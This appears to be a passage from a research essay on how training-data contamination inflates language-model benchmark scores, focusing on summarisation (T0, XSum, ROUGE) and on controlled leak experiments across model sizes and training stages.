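The 16 points mostly estimate the effect of training-split exposure, although T0 was built on T5, whose web corpus may include some XSum test pages. The subtraction removes any benefit of task exposure that was equal across datasets, since training on news summarisation should have helped T0 on Newsroom too. But T0 may have lost points on Newsroom by imitating the style of CNN or BBC summaries, in which case 16 points is too high.

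Goyal and colleagues report the same pattern for scores that don't count shared words. On BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts, T0 is ahead on XSum (0.896 against 0.869) and behind on Newsroom (0.849 against 0.859). The same is true on QAEval, which checks whether a summary answers questions drawn from the reference (0.208 against 0.119 on XSum, and 0.125 against 0.142 on Newsroom). T0 therefore seems to have learned something about which facts the references include, as well as how they are worded.

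The comparison covers only two exposed datasets and one unexposed one, though, because CNN and the Daily Mail belong to the same training dataset. Goyal and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores. With 500 articles, chance could easily explain the 0.77-point gap on Newsroom but not the 15-point lead on XSum.

### Rival explanations

Training on Newsroom probably does improve a model's scores on it substantially, judging by the results of PEGASUS, an older summarisation model. Goyal and colleagues used a version of PEGASUS fine-tuned on each dataset, including Newsroom, so its lead over GPT-3 indicates how much a model can gain by learning that dataset's references.

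| Test articles | PEGASUS's lead over GPT-3 | T0's lead over GPT-3 | T0's lead as a share of PEGASUS's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 3.52 | 3.75 | 107% |
| Daily Mail | 8.57 | 5.87 | 68% |
| XSum | 19.03 | 15.24 | 80% |
| Newsroom | 13.50 | −0.77 | −6% |

Dedicated training raised PEGASUS's score on Newsroom by 13.5 points, but T0, which was not tuned on Newsroom, gained nothing there. On the datasets in its mixture, T0 gained between two thirds and all of what PEGASUS gained from dedicated training. The effect is much larger for XSum than for CNN, and the PEGASUS results suggest this is because an ordinary summary is much further from XSum's references, so learning their style raises scores more. Averaging the estimates into one figure for the inflation from instruction tuning would therefore be a mistake.

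GPT-3 is also much larger than T0, with 175 billion parameters to T0's 11 billion or so. A general advantage for the larger model cancels out in the subtraction, so size can explain the result only if it matters much more for some news datasets than for others. GPT-3 would have to be at a large disadvantage on BBC articles and at none on Newsroom's, which is hard to believe because readers were satisfied with its summaries of BBC articles.

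Differences in prompts are a more plausible problem, but Goyal and colleagues gave the two models similar length instructions. They asked GPT-3 for three sentences on CNN and the Daily Mail, two on Newsroom and one on XSum, and asked T0 for "3 to 4", "2 to 3" and "1". GPT-3 still wrote longer sentences. On BBC articles from 2022, its one-sentence summaries averaged 27.7 words and T0's averaged 20.0, while XSum's references average about 23.

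The formula for ROUGE-L $F_1$ gives a rough limit on the effect of this length difference. With $\ell$ matching words, the score is $2\ell$ divided by the combined length of summary and reference. If GPT-3 had cut its summaries from 27.7 to 20.0 words without losing any matches, its score would have risen by a factor of about (27.7 + 23.2)/(20.0 + 23.2) = 1.18, from 20.6 to 24.3. T0 would still have led by more than 11 points on XSum.

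It is not known whether GPT-3 trained on CNN/DailyMail or XSum. If it did, its scores on them would be too high, and the true effect of T0's training would be larger than the estimate. There is some evidence of such exposure in later OpenAI models. *BHASA* (2023), a test suite for Southeast Asian languages, reports that some summaries by GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 contained facts that were in the reference summary but not in the BBC article being summarised. A follow-up test, in which the models had to fill in missing names, indicated that they had seen at least some of the articles.

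However, text-davinci-002 shows little sign of having learned the reference summaries. It scored lower on CNN and the Daily Mail than earlier researchers did by copying the first three sentences of each article.

Only exposure to Newsroom would bias the estimate upwards, by raising GPT-3's score on the control dataset. To account for the whole XSum result, that exposure would have to have raised GPT-3's ROUGE-L by 16 points, from about 6 to 22, and 6 is implausibly low for any competent summary. The CNN estimate is more fragile, because a boost of 4.5 points would cancel it.

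The comparison is good evidence that tuning on XSum's training split raised T0's XSum score a lot, probably by more than ten points. The evidence for CNN/DailyMail also suggests an increase, but I wouldn't be surprised if the true effect were two points or eight.

### What readers preferred

A higher ROUGE score might still reflect better summaries. T0 could have learned from its training articles what matters in a news story, and the score would then be well earned. Goyal and colleagues' human study is the best check on this. Besides the 100 BBC articles, it covered 100 from CNN, also published in 2022, and the third model in it was T0. The three annotators for each article picked the best and the worst summary, with ties allowed and no definition of quality. These are the majority votes:

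| Model | CNN: best | CNN: worst | BBC: best | BBC: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 30% | 29% |
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 57% | 15% |

T0 had a higher ROUGE-L than GPT-3 on the CNN test set, but annotators judged its summary of CNN articles the worst two times out of three. They said T0's summaries were short, included irrelevant details such as long quotations, and missed key points. T0 did reasonably well on BBC articles, but annotators still preferred GPT-3 by 27 percentage points, even though T0 leads by 15 points of ROUGE-L on XSum.

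Annotators also preferred T0's summaries to BRIO's on the BBC articles, although BRIO has the higher ROUGE-L on XSum (41.04 against 35.84). They often rejected BRIO's summaries as misleading or wrong. Goyal and colleagues suggest that T0's other training tasks reduced the harm from training on XSum. If so, BRIO's more concentrated training on XSum raised its benchmark score but made readers less likely to prefer its summaries.

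Length may account for some of the CNN result. T0's summaries averaged about 40 words and GPT-3's about 68. Goyal and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a summary's length and the votes it got (0.17 on CNN), but for CNN they compared GPT-3 with BRIO, the runner-up, and not with T0.

The study shows that T0 kept the style of its training datasets on the 2022 articles, which it cannot have seen, but it doesn't measure inflation because nobody calculated ROUGE for those articles. One measure of style is the share of two-word sequences in a summary that don't occur in the article. GPT-3's share was almost the same for both sources, 40.7% on CNN and 42.3% on the BBC. T0's share rose from 45.2% on CNN to 66.7% on the BBC, towards that of XSum's heavily reworded references. T0's summary of a CNN story about a police shooting in Toronto opens with "NEW:", a label that CNN used in its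 bullet points for fresh developments but that doesn't appear in the article.

### Poor references and the benefits of instruction tuning

ROUGE scores differ from readers' ratings partly because many of the reference summaries are bad. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers rate summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail and 100 XSum articles. For each summary, three workers judged whether it was faithful to the article and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

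| Summaries | CNN/DailyMail: faithful | CNN/DailyMail: relevance | XSum: faithful | XSum: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 0.84 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 3.00 |
| PEGASUS, tuned on the dataset | 0.97 | 4.38 | 0.57 | 3.85 |
| GPT-3 (175B), instruction only | 0.76 | 3.50 | 0.80 | 3.52 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3 (350M), instruction only | 0.88 | 4.26 | 0.81 | 3.87 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3 (175B), instruction only | 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.28 |

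Raters judged only 37% of XSum's references faithful to their articles. Each reference is the article's opening sentence, which is removed from the input and often contains names and facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. A model trained on XSum learns to supply such details whether or not the input contains them, and PEGASUS's summaries were faithful only 57% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also saw this without any training. When they put five XSum articles and their references into the prompt, the share of faithful summaries from the largest instruction-tuned GPT-3 fell from 0.97 to 0.77, while its coherence rating rose from 4.41 to 4.83. Both changes brought it closer to PEGASUS (0.57 and 4.73). Because the model and the test articles were the same in both conditions, this is better evidence than the T0 comparison that exposure to XSum's references changes how a model summarises.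 However, training on thousands of examples could have a different effect from putting five in a prompt.

They then paid freelance writers to summarise 50 articles from each dataset. On XSum, systems with higher ROUGE-L against the original references tended to be less faithful, but the correlation became clearly positive when the freelancers' summaries served as references. The original references were less of a problem on CNN/DailyMail, where ROUGE-L tracked relevance fairly well. Among large language models, a gap of more than 5 points of ROUGE-L usually went with better human ratings, but summaries from models tuned on the dataset still scored higher than equally relevant summaries from other models. Even without this bias, T0's leads of 3.75 and 5.87 points are about the size at which a real difference becomes detectable.

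The table also shows that instruction tuning can greatly improve zero-shot summaries, as judged by human raters who aren't comparing them with a reference. The plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 often ignored the request for a summary, and an instruction-tuned model 500 times smaller got better ratings. If a base model scores 15 on XSum and its Flan-tuned version scores 35, some of those 20 points probably come from the model now doing what the prompt asks, so the inflation is probably less than 20 points.

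This benefit is less clearly separate from overlap. Without access to OpenAI's training data, Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the benefit came from good summarisation examples, training on human preferences, or the variety of tasks.

### Datasets released before and after a model's training data

Li and Flanigan compared exposed and unexposed datasets on a larger scale, using dates instead of training lists. In principle, a model can't have trained on a dataset released after its developers finished collecting data. They tested 12 models, from the original GPT-3 to GPT-3.5-Turbo, LLaMA and Vicuna, on 16 classification datasets released between 2009 and 2023. For each model and dataset, they checked whether accuracy exceeded the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer.

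Models beat this baseline significantly more often on datasets released before the models' training data were collected, both zero-shot and with examples in the prompt. For later datasets with no sign of exposure, Li and Flanigan found only one statistically significant improvement over the baseline, by an early GPT-3 version on a sentiment dataset.

One objection is that newer datasets may be harder, since researchers tend to build benchmarks that current models fail. Li and Flanigan dropped tasks known to be difficult for language models and showed that, for the remaining datasets, the accuracy of models fine-tuned on each one had essentially no relationship with its release year ($R^2$ = 0.001). This partly answers the objection, but a task can be easy to learn from training examples and still hard to do from an instruction. The newer datasets include unusual tasks, such as checking statements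 against wills and classifying the language of central bankers, which would be harder to work out from a short prompt.

The comparison also has few unexposed datasets. For LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna, it used thirteen earlier datasets and only three later ones. Release dates are not a fully reliable guide to exposure either. The dataset on central bankers came out after the GPT-3 models' training data was collected, but its makers had already run it through OpenAI's service, and Li and Flanigan suspect that it entered the training data that way.

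Li and Flanigan also looked directly at the tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models that other groups made by further training LLaMA. Alpaca's data had eight examples resembling the sentiment dataset SST-2, and its accuracy there was 14.6% above LLaMA's. Vicuna's data had 33 resembling the inference dataset RTE, and its accuracy rose by 10.6%. But Alpaca also improved by 24.2% on CREPE, for which the search found no examples. Across the table, the average change is about +7% for the six cases with at least one example and −2% for the eighteen with none. This fits Li and Flanigan's view that a few examples can help, though six cases that vary this much are weak evidence.

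Li and Flanigan's strongest case is Spider, a dataset in which a model must turn a question into a database query. They withheld the names of the database's tables and columns and counted how often a model still produced the dataset's exact query. Models that did so more often were also more accurate when given the names (correlation 0.88). Some of this correlation must arise because better models are better at both guessing likely names and writing queries. Li and Flanigan accept that they can't say how much of the accuracy comes from exposure to the dataset.

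None of the 17 datasets tests summarisation, where the method would be harder to use because ROUGE has no natural zero point like the majority baseline in classification. GPT-3's ROUGE-L also differs by 7.5 points between the Daily Mail and XSum for reasons unrelated to dates. The study supports the general claim that scores from 2020 to 2023 on older public datasets were too high for a zero-shot test. It gives no figure to subtract from a summarisation score, and its finding that models rarely beat the baseline on new tasks applies only to that generation of models.

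### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Very little recent work repeats the T0 comparison. Newsroom can't serve as the unexposed dataset for a Flan-tuned model, because Flan includes it. A proper test would need a model with known training data and a summarisation dataset from outside Flan whose references have a distinctive style. Each of the newer studies changes either the model's training, the articles, or the references.

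Wang, Meng and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct measurement in *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models*. They combined training data from eight multilingual datasets, including BBC news and a translated version of SAMSum, and tuned open models on 19,530 examples. They also screened the test items for signs of memorisation, to keep suspect items below 1%.

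| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Relevance, rated by GPT-4o | Hallucinations in 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B-16k before tuning | 22.9 | 13.9 | 4.52 | 12 |
| Vicuna-13B-16k after tuning | 38.0 | 30.2 | 4.66 | 17 |
| GPT-4 | 25.7 | 16.4 | 4.75 | 8 |

After tuning, Vicuna's ROUGE-1 score rose by 15 points, to 12 above GPT-4's, but human checkers found more invented content in its summaries. LLaMA-2-13B showed the same pattern, with hallucinations rising from 17 to 23 in 100 summaries. Differences of five or six could be chance, but Wang and colleagues reasonably suggest that hallucinations increased because the reference summaries contain information from outside the documents.

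This design is better than comparing T0 with GPT-3 because the model is the same before and after tuning. It's worse because the researchers tuned on all eight datasets and tested on the same eight, so the gain combines learning each dataset's style with learning to summarise at all. The tuned models were also much more concise, which GPT-4o rated highly and users may well want. Leaving one dataset out of the tuning data would have separated these effects.

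Two other studies varied the articles used for testing. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, tested 19 small models on CNN/DailyMail, XSum, Newsroom and a new set of BBC articles from January to March 2024. XSum is the closest comparison for the new set because both come from the BBC. The models' average BERTScore is 0.6 points lower on the new articles than on XSum, a small difference given that the models' scores range from 39 to 74. Sixteen of the 19 models score lower on the new set, by at most 1.6 points.

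Xu and colleagues' result suggests that having possibly seen the older articles gave the models little help in summarising them, though this is uncertain for models released later in 2024, whose training data might include the "new" articles. The study replaced the datasets' references with summaries by two larger language models, so a small model that had learned XSum's style gained nothing from it. The result therefore does not show that exposure to XSum hardly matters.

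*BriefMe* (2025) has a similar result for legal briefs, where the task is to write a heading that summarises an argument. The researchers collected 168 briefs published after the models' training data ended. A language model judged the headings, and its scores were on average only 0.7% lower for these briefs than for the older ones. Here too the judge had no reason to reward a particular dataset's style, so the result is evidence about leaked documents and only weak evidence about training-split exposure.

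*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human references with summaries by much stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models) on five datasets, none of them CNN/DailyMail, XSum or SAMSum. People preferred the human reference to each model's summary in 66% to 90% of comparisons, so Zhang and colleagues' criticism of references doesn't apply to every dataset.

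Because the models might have trained on the public reference summaries, Liu and colleagues had crowd workers write 120 new ones without AI tools. The human advantage grew on every dataset, by 0.04 to 0.09 points on a five-point scale for informativeness and by 0.03 to 0.08 for faithfulness. They conclude that contamination had made the gap between humans and models look smaller than it was.

The wider gap doesn't show that the models had benefited from seeing the old references. Annotators rated each summary on its own merits, and the models' summaries were the same in both conditions, so any such benefit would have raised the models' ratings both times. The gap most likely widened because the new human summaries were slightly better than the old ones. Testing whether exposure had helped the models would have required new documents as well.

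## Experiments that add test data to training on purpose

The comparison of T0 with GPT-3 needs a rough correction for the difficulty of each dataset, because the two models differ in much more than their exposure to news summaries. Experimenters who control the training data can avoid this correction by training two copies of a model identically, except that one copy's data include a benchmark's test items, and scoring both on the benchmark.

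The gap between the two scores can still overstate the inflation, because the test items are also extra practice at the task. A third copy corrects for that. It gets the same amount of extra material from the same dataset, but none of the test items. If $S_{\text{base}}$, $S_{\text{similar}}$ and $S_{\text{leak}}$ are the scores of the copies with no extra material, similar material and test items, then

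$$
S_{\text{leak}}-S_{\text{base}}=(S_{\text{similar}}-S_{\text{base}})+(S_{\text{leak}}-S_{\text{similar}}).
$$

The first bracket is the gain from more training on the dataset, and the second is the gain from training on these particular test items. A study without the third copy can measure only the sum of the two.

### Leaking summaries to GPT-2 Large

Palavalli and colleagues trained all three copies for CNN/DailyMail, SAMSum and XSum. They used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, and took three sets of equal size from each dataset: one for ordinary fine-tuning, one of similar data and one for testing. In the leak condition, they continued GPT-2's pretraining on the test set plus 10,000 samples of web text, then fine-tuned the model on the fine-tuning set. The control used the similar data in place of the test set and was otherwise identical. They repeated each condition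 with three random orderings of the data and averaged the scores.

| Training of GPT-2 Large | CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 | SAMSum, ROUGE-1 | XSum, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond its original pretraining | 21.98 | 11.73 | 12.52 |
| Fine-tuning on the training set (baseline) | 27.22 | 32.95 | 26.28 |
| Similar data, then fine-tuning on the training set | 29.81 | 33.61 | 26.43 |
| Test data, then fine-tuning on the training set | 29.84 | 34.34 | 26.53 |
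| Fine-tuning on the test set instead | 33.60 | 36.36 | 29.87 |

On CNN/DailyMail, adding the test set to the training data raised ROUGE-1 by 2.62 points, from 27.22 to 29.84. Adding similar data instead raised it to 29.81, so training on the test articles and their summaries accounts for only 0.03 points of the gain. The scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5 between orderings. The same difference between test data and similar data is 0.73 points on SAMSum and 0.10 on XSum.

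Leaking the same items at the fine-tuning stage had a much larger effect. When Palavalli and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on the test set instead of the training set, it scored 6.38 points above the baseline on CNN/DailyMail, 3.41 on SAMSum and 3.59 on XSum. Both models trained on the same amount of data from the same dataset, so these comparisons don't need a third copy of the model.

It isn't clear why the stage matters so much. Fine-tuning on other articles always followed the earlier leak and may have overwritten whatever the model had stored. The two stages also presented the data differently, in blocks of 1,024 tokens during continued pretraining and one example at a time during fine-tuning.

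Even the model fine-tuned on the test set was far from reproducing the references, which would have scored 100. GPT-3.5 scored 38.70 on CNN/DailyMail with only an instruction, five points more than a GPT-2 model trained on the test references.

### Altered copies of the test set

Training data can contain a benchmark in altered form, so Palavalli and colleagues also leaked four altered versions of each test set. In one SAMSum dialogue, Anita tells two friends that she has reached the station in Bologna. The reference summary is "Anita is at Bologna station." The table shows what the model was given in each condition, and its ROUGE-1 score minus that of a control trained on similar data in the same form.

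| Leak | Text for this dialogue | CNN/DailyMail | SAMSum | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | dialogue, then reference | +0.03 | +0.73 | +0.10 |
| Shuffled | the same, with web text between examples | +0.87 | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| Summary only | reference | −0.53 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Rewritten | dialogue, then a longer summary by GPT-3.5 | +0.15 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Reordered | reference, then dialogue | +0.41 | +0.11 | +0.98 |

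Most of these differences are small enough to be noise. Twelve of the fifteen are positive, though, and their average is 0.23, so the leaks probably helped a little. The evidence is clearer on SAMSum with ROUGE-2, which should respond more to remembered phrases. The verbatim leak scored 10.76 and its control scored 10.27, with standard deviations of about 0.15.

Leaking only the summaries helped little and sometimes lowered scores. On XSum, the model scored 1.8 points below the baseline, about the same as the control. Palavalli and colleagues say that this leak underperformed the baseline on every dataset, which is true of ROUGE-L but not of ROUGE-1. They suspect that summaries alone are too different from the test format to help. Reference summaries that appear by themselves in a web crawl may therefore inflate scores less than one might fear, at least for a model of this size.

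The rewritten leak shows why each condition needs its own control. On CNN/DailyMail, it scored 31.31 and its control scored 31.16, because GPT-3.5's summaries were good training material for ROUGE-1 on this dataset, whichever articles they described. Without the control, the result would look alarming, since the rewritten leak scored higher than the verbatim leak and text search usually can't find rewritten summaries.

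Palavalli and colleagues still recommend that developers prioritise detecting such rewritten copies, and their question-answering results support this better than their summarisation results do. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, training on rewritten answers to test questions raised scores by 2.1 points more than training on rewritten answers to other questions. Verbatim leaks also raised scores more in question answering than in summarisation, adding 7.9 points beyond the control on the Children's Book Test, a multiple-choice benchmark. A model can presumably memorise an answer of a few words more easily than a summary of fifty.

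### Which condition resembles an instruction mixture

A model tuned on the training splits in Flan most resembles the baseline, which was trained on other articles from the same dataset. The baseline scored higher than GPT-2 Large before fine-tuning, by 5 points on CNN/DailyMail, 14 on XSum and 21 on SAMSum. On XSum and SAMSum, these gains were far larger than the gain from any leak of test data.

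These gains overstate what training-split exposure would add to a modern system's scores, because the original GPT-2 was poor at following a request for a summary. GPT-3.5, a better comparison, scored 37.92 on SAMSum from an instruction alone, five points above the baseline, but 24.21 on XSum, two points below it. Training on XSum articles was therefore enough for a small 2019 model to outscore GPT-3.5 on XSum, which is consistent with T0's large lead there.

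Fine-tuning on the test set is the condition closest to a mixture that contains test items by mistake, because instruction tuning is also fine-tuning, usually comes late, and uses pairs of articles and summaries. However, the gains of three to six points don't predict the effect of such a mixture. Palavalli and colleagues fine-tuned only on test items, whereas a mixture like FLAN gives each dataset less than 2% of the examples, and training may never reach a particular article. That should make the effect smaller, but a larger model would probably remember more of the test items it did see.

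Leaks at this stage can have large effects on other tasks. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) describes models trained on benchmarks' training splits, then with the test prompts added, and then with the test items added too. Scores rose at each step, and after the last step models with 1.3 billion parameters outscored models with 65 billion on most tasks.

An XSum page that enters a model through a web crawl, before tuning on Flan, is closer to the earlier leak, which had almost no effect beyond practice. This is reassuring only to the extent that results from GPT-2 Large hold for other models. Palavalli and colleagues tested only that model, and only leaks near the end of pretraining. GPT-2's original pretraining data are not public. If they already included some of the test articles, the "clean" models were not entirely clean and the measured effects are too small.

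### Articles without summaries, and repeated copies

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, avoided the last problem by training GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens of general text. For one version, they added all 11,490 CNN/DailyMail test articles to the training data. For another, they added the same articles, each followed by the test prompt ("TL;DR:") and its reference summary. They trained each version three times.

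| Added to pretraining | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.76 | 8.33 | 16.44 |
| Test articles | 26.84 | 9.03 | 17.91 |
| Test articles, prompt and reference summaries | 28.80 | 10.65 | 19.49 |

Training on the test articles alone raised ROUGE-1 by about two points, and adding the prompts and summaries raised it by another two. The first gain is uncertain because the clean model's score had a standard deviation of 1.33 across the three runs, but the second is more certain.

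But this experiment did not include a copy of the model trained on similar data from outside the test set. The version with summaries was trained on more than 11,000 examples of what should follow "TL;DR:", and examples from the CNN/DailyMail training set would have taught it the same thing. Given Palavalli and colleagues' controls, much of the four-point gain probably comes from practice at the task. Neither result justifies subtracting four points from the score of a model whose pretraining data include the test set.

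Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of copies of the test set from 0 to 20. ROUGE kept rising with more copies, but UniEval, a model-based score that rates summaries for qualities such as coherence and relevance, rose at first and then began to fall at around ten copies. The researchers attribute the difference to ROUGE's reliance on words shared with the reference summaries, which a model is more likely to reproduce after training on them repeatedly.

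Their test on a larger model is less informative. They trained GPT-2 Large from scratch on 19.8 billion tokens, with and without 60 copies of the test set, including its summaries. ROUGE-1 was 28.43 with the copies and 27.47 without. They ran each version only once, and the one-point difference is smaller than the run-to-run variation of the small clean model. These results therefore don't show that larger models benefit less.

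### Number of copies and model size

Machine translation provides better evidence on size, and its usual score, BLEU, also counts n-grams shared with a reference. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens, after removing test items that already occurred in the data. They then resumed training from versions of these clean models saved partway through, mixing in 1, 10 or 100 copies of a 2023 translation test set.

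Copies that paired each source text with its translation inflated scores by up to about 9 BLEU points in the smaller model and 30 in the larger. On average, the inflation was 2.5 times as large in the larger model. It generally increased with the number of copies. Leaking only the source texts or only the translations had small and inconsistent effects, similar to the result for bare summaries.

Practice can't explain most of the largest effects. Kocyigit and colleagues leaked the 2023 edition of the benchmark into training but not the 2024 edition, and gains were up to 26 points larger on the 2023 edition. The test items themselves had a much stronger effect here than Palavalli and colleagues found for summaries. This could be because the 8-billion-parameter model is about ten times the size of GPT-2 Large, because some leaks contained 100 copies of the test data, or because the models had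 no fine-tuning afterwards. So the small effects in GPT-2 Large may not hold for the larger models that people now use for summarisation.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, tested more combinations of size and repetition, using multiple-choice questions. They added different groups of questions to the same model's training data different numbers of times and kept one group out as the control. The table gives accuracy in per cent for models each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which the earlier "Chinchilla" study recommended as an efficient use of computing power.

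| Parameters | Not leaked | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.22 | 48.14 | 56.92 | 80.70 | 96.45 |
| 350 million | 44.72 | 55.69 | 69.90 | 89.20 | 95.50 |
| 774 million | 49.16 | 64.76 | 81.30 | 92.95 | 96.05 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.06 | 67.61 | 82.32 | 91.85 | 95.40 |

With four copies of the leaked questions in the training data, inflation rises from 6 points in the smallest model to about 16 in the two largest. It falls with model size, from 54 points to 43, when there are 144 copies, because every model gets nearly all the leaked questions right and the larger models do better on the questions that weren't leaked. The claim that inflation grows with model size is therefore fair only for leaks too small for the models to memorise completely.

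Further training on other data shrinks the gain from leaked test data. When Bordt and colleagues trained their smallest model on 15 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, even 12 copies of the test data spread through training made no measurable difference to its scores. They also added benchmark data four times to the training of a partly trained OLMo-7B, which raised accuracy by 17 points on average. Another 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain, leaving about two points.

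Further training doesn't always erase the effect of the added test data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that 144 copies still had a significant effect after further training on five times the Chinchilla amount of data. In Kocyigit and colleagues' largest leak, German-to-English BLEU jumped to about 70, then fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 steps. Scores were inflated most when the copies were spread evenly through training, which Kocyigit and colleagues think is also the more realistic case because developers usually shuffle their data.

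### Answers written in free text

To recite a leaked summary, a model has to get a long series of tokens right, whereas a multiple-choice question only requires it to rank the right option first. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied leaked test data in a task with written-out answers, using the competition problems in MATH. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch, on data with 0 to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems and their solutions.

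Scores stayed near those of the clean models with up to about ten copies of the test data in training, then jumped to nearly the maximum at around 100 copies. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The gains disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, as one would expect from memorisation. However, models this small can solve almost no competition problems, so the experiment was unlikely to detect any real improvement in mathematics.

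These are large amounts of test data. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up 2% of the largest model's training data and a fifth of the smallest's. By comparison, one copy of the CNN/DailyMail test set was about 0.3% of Jiang and colleagues' data.

The probabilities that a model assigns to the reference solutions are much more sensitive to a leak than its score. A single copy of the test data did not improve scores, but almost all the models trained on it had a lower loss on those solutions than Schaeffer and colleagues' estimate for a clean model with unlimited computing power. That estimate extrapolates a curve from five small models, so the comparison shouldn't be taken too literally, but the leak was still detectable.

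Length is one reason for the difference. If a model gives the next token of a stored answer a probability of $p_t$, and picks tokens at random according to these probabilities, its chance of reciting all $T$ tokens is

$$
P(T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t=\exp\!\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t\right),\qquad \ell_t=-\log p_t .
$$

If every $p_t$ is 0.99, the chance of reciting the whole answer is 79% for 23 tokens, 57% for 56 tokens (the average CNN/DailyMail reference) and 2% for 400 tokens. In practice, the loss usually falls as the answer goes on and the model has more of it to continue from. Schaeffer and colleagues fit this decline with $\ell_t\approx E+A\,t^{-\alpha}$. If $E$ is well above zero, long answers are almost impossible to recite. With many copies of the test data in training, $E$ approaches zero, and if $\alpha$ is also above 1, the losses shrink fast enough for a model to recite answers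 of any length.

The effect of contamination on scores also depends on temperature. At temperature 0 a model always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures it picks less probable tokens more often, so it is less likely to reproduce a memorised answer. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but only about halved the scores of models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test data. Palavalli and colleagues generated summaries at temperature 0, so random sampling did not reduce any effect of memorisation on their scores.

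The effects of length and temperature should carry over to summaries, and XSum's references are short enough to be easy to reproduce. The sudden jump at 100 copies probably won't carry over, because a partly memorised solution usually scores zero on MATH, while a partly memorised summary still earns ROUGE points for every matching word. That fits the steady rise in ROUGE that Jiang and colleagues saw between 0 and 20 copies.

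### Training after the leak

When a benchmark leaks into pretraining data, later training stages may bring the effect back or erase it. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) and two Gemma 3 models (1 and 4 billion) on another 25 billion tokens each. For one copy of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included each test item from GSM8K and from MBPP, a programming benchmark, five times. By the end of this training, the contaminated copies had almost no advantage.

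Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained the models further on the benchmarks' clean training splits, using either ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and gets rewards for good ones. In nearly every case the contaminated copy again scored higher, by two to four points. After fine-tuning, the contaminated copies did better only on the leaked benchmarks, but after reinforcement learning they also did somewhat better on two other benchmarks, GSMPlus and HumanEval, which Kocyigit and Yildirim interpret as a sign of more general learning.

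The GSMPlus result only weakly supports that interpretation because its questions are edited versions of GSM8K questions, so remembering the originals could help. The gaps are also small given the size of the tests. For GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the paper's formula gives a margin of error of almost four points on the difference between two models that each get about 60% right, not counting variation between training runs. The repeated pattern across models is more convincing than any single gap.

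Larger models gained more on GSM8K relative to GSMPlus with fine-tuning, but less with reinforcement learning. These trends are suggestive at best because they rest on only two sizes from each model family.

Schaeffer and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on a clean training split. This lowered the loss on MATH test solutions for models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test set, made no difference at ten, and raised the loss above that, apparently because the models lost solutions they had memorised. These results are compatible with Kocyigit and Yildirim's, who used five copies, in the range where fine-tuning helped, and measured the gap between contaminated and clean models, which can widen while both improve.

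For summarisation, the closest evidence suggests that leaking test data before fine-tuning does little to inflate scores after it. This evidence comes from Palavalli and colleagues' experiment and from *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025), which covers code summarisation, in which a model describes program code in words. In the latter, leaking pairs of code and description before fine-tuning made RoBERTa and GPT-2 score better on some measures and worse on others. Both studies used old, small models, however, and Kocyigit and Yildirim's results are a reason to repeat the test on newer ones. The obvious experiment is to leak XSum's test pages to a current base model, tune it on a Flan-style mixture, and compare it with a copy that had the same tuning but never saw those pages.

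### Leaked answers that can't be worked out

The most recent of these experiments, *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026), removes practice from the comparison almost entirely. It uses 2,048 small programming tasks, each with a code name and four possible values to insert into a program. Only one value makes the program work correctly, and nothing in the task indicates which. A model can score above the 25% expected from guessing only if it has learned which value goes with which code name.

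Singh fine-tuned two versions each of Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, both far larger than most of the models in the other experiments. The two versions trained on the answers to different halves of the tasks, so every task has one version that trained on its answer and one that didn't. The training data contained 32 copies of each answer in each of two formats.

| Model | Type of program | Accuracy without the leak | Accuracy with the leak | Effect, in points |
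|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 |

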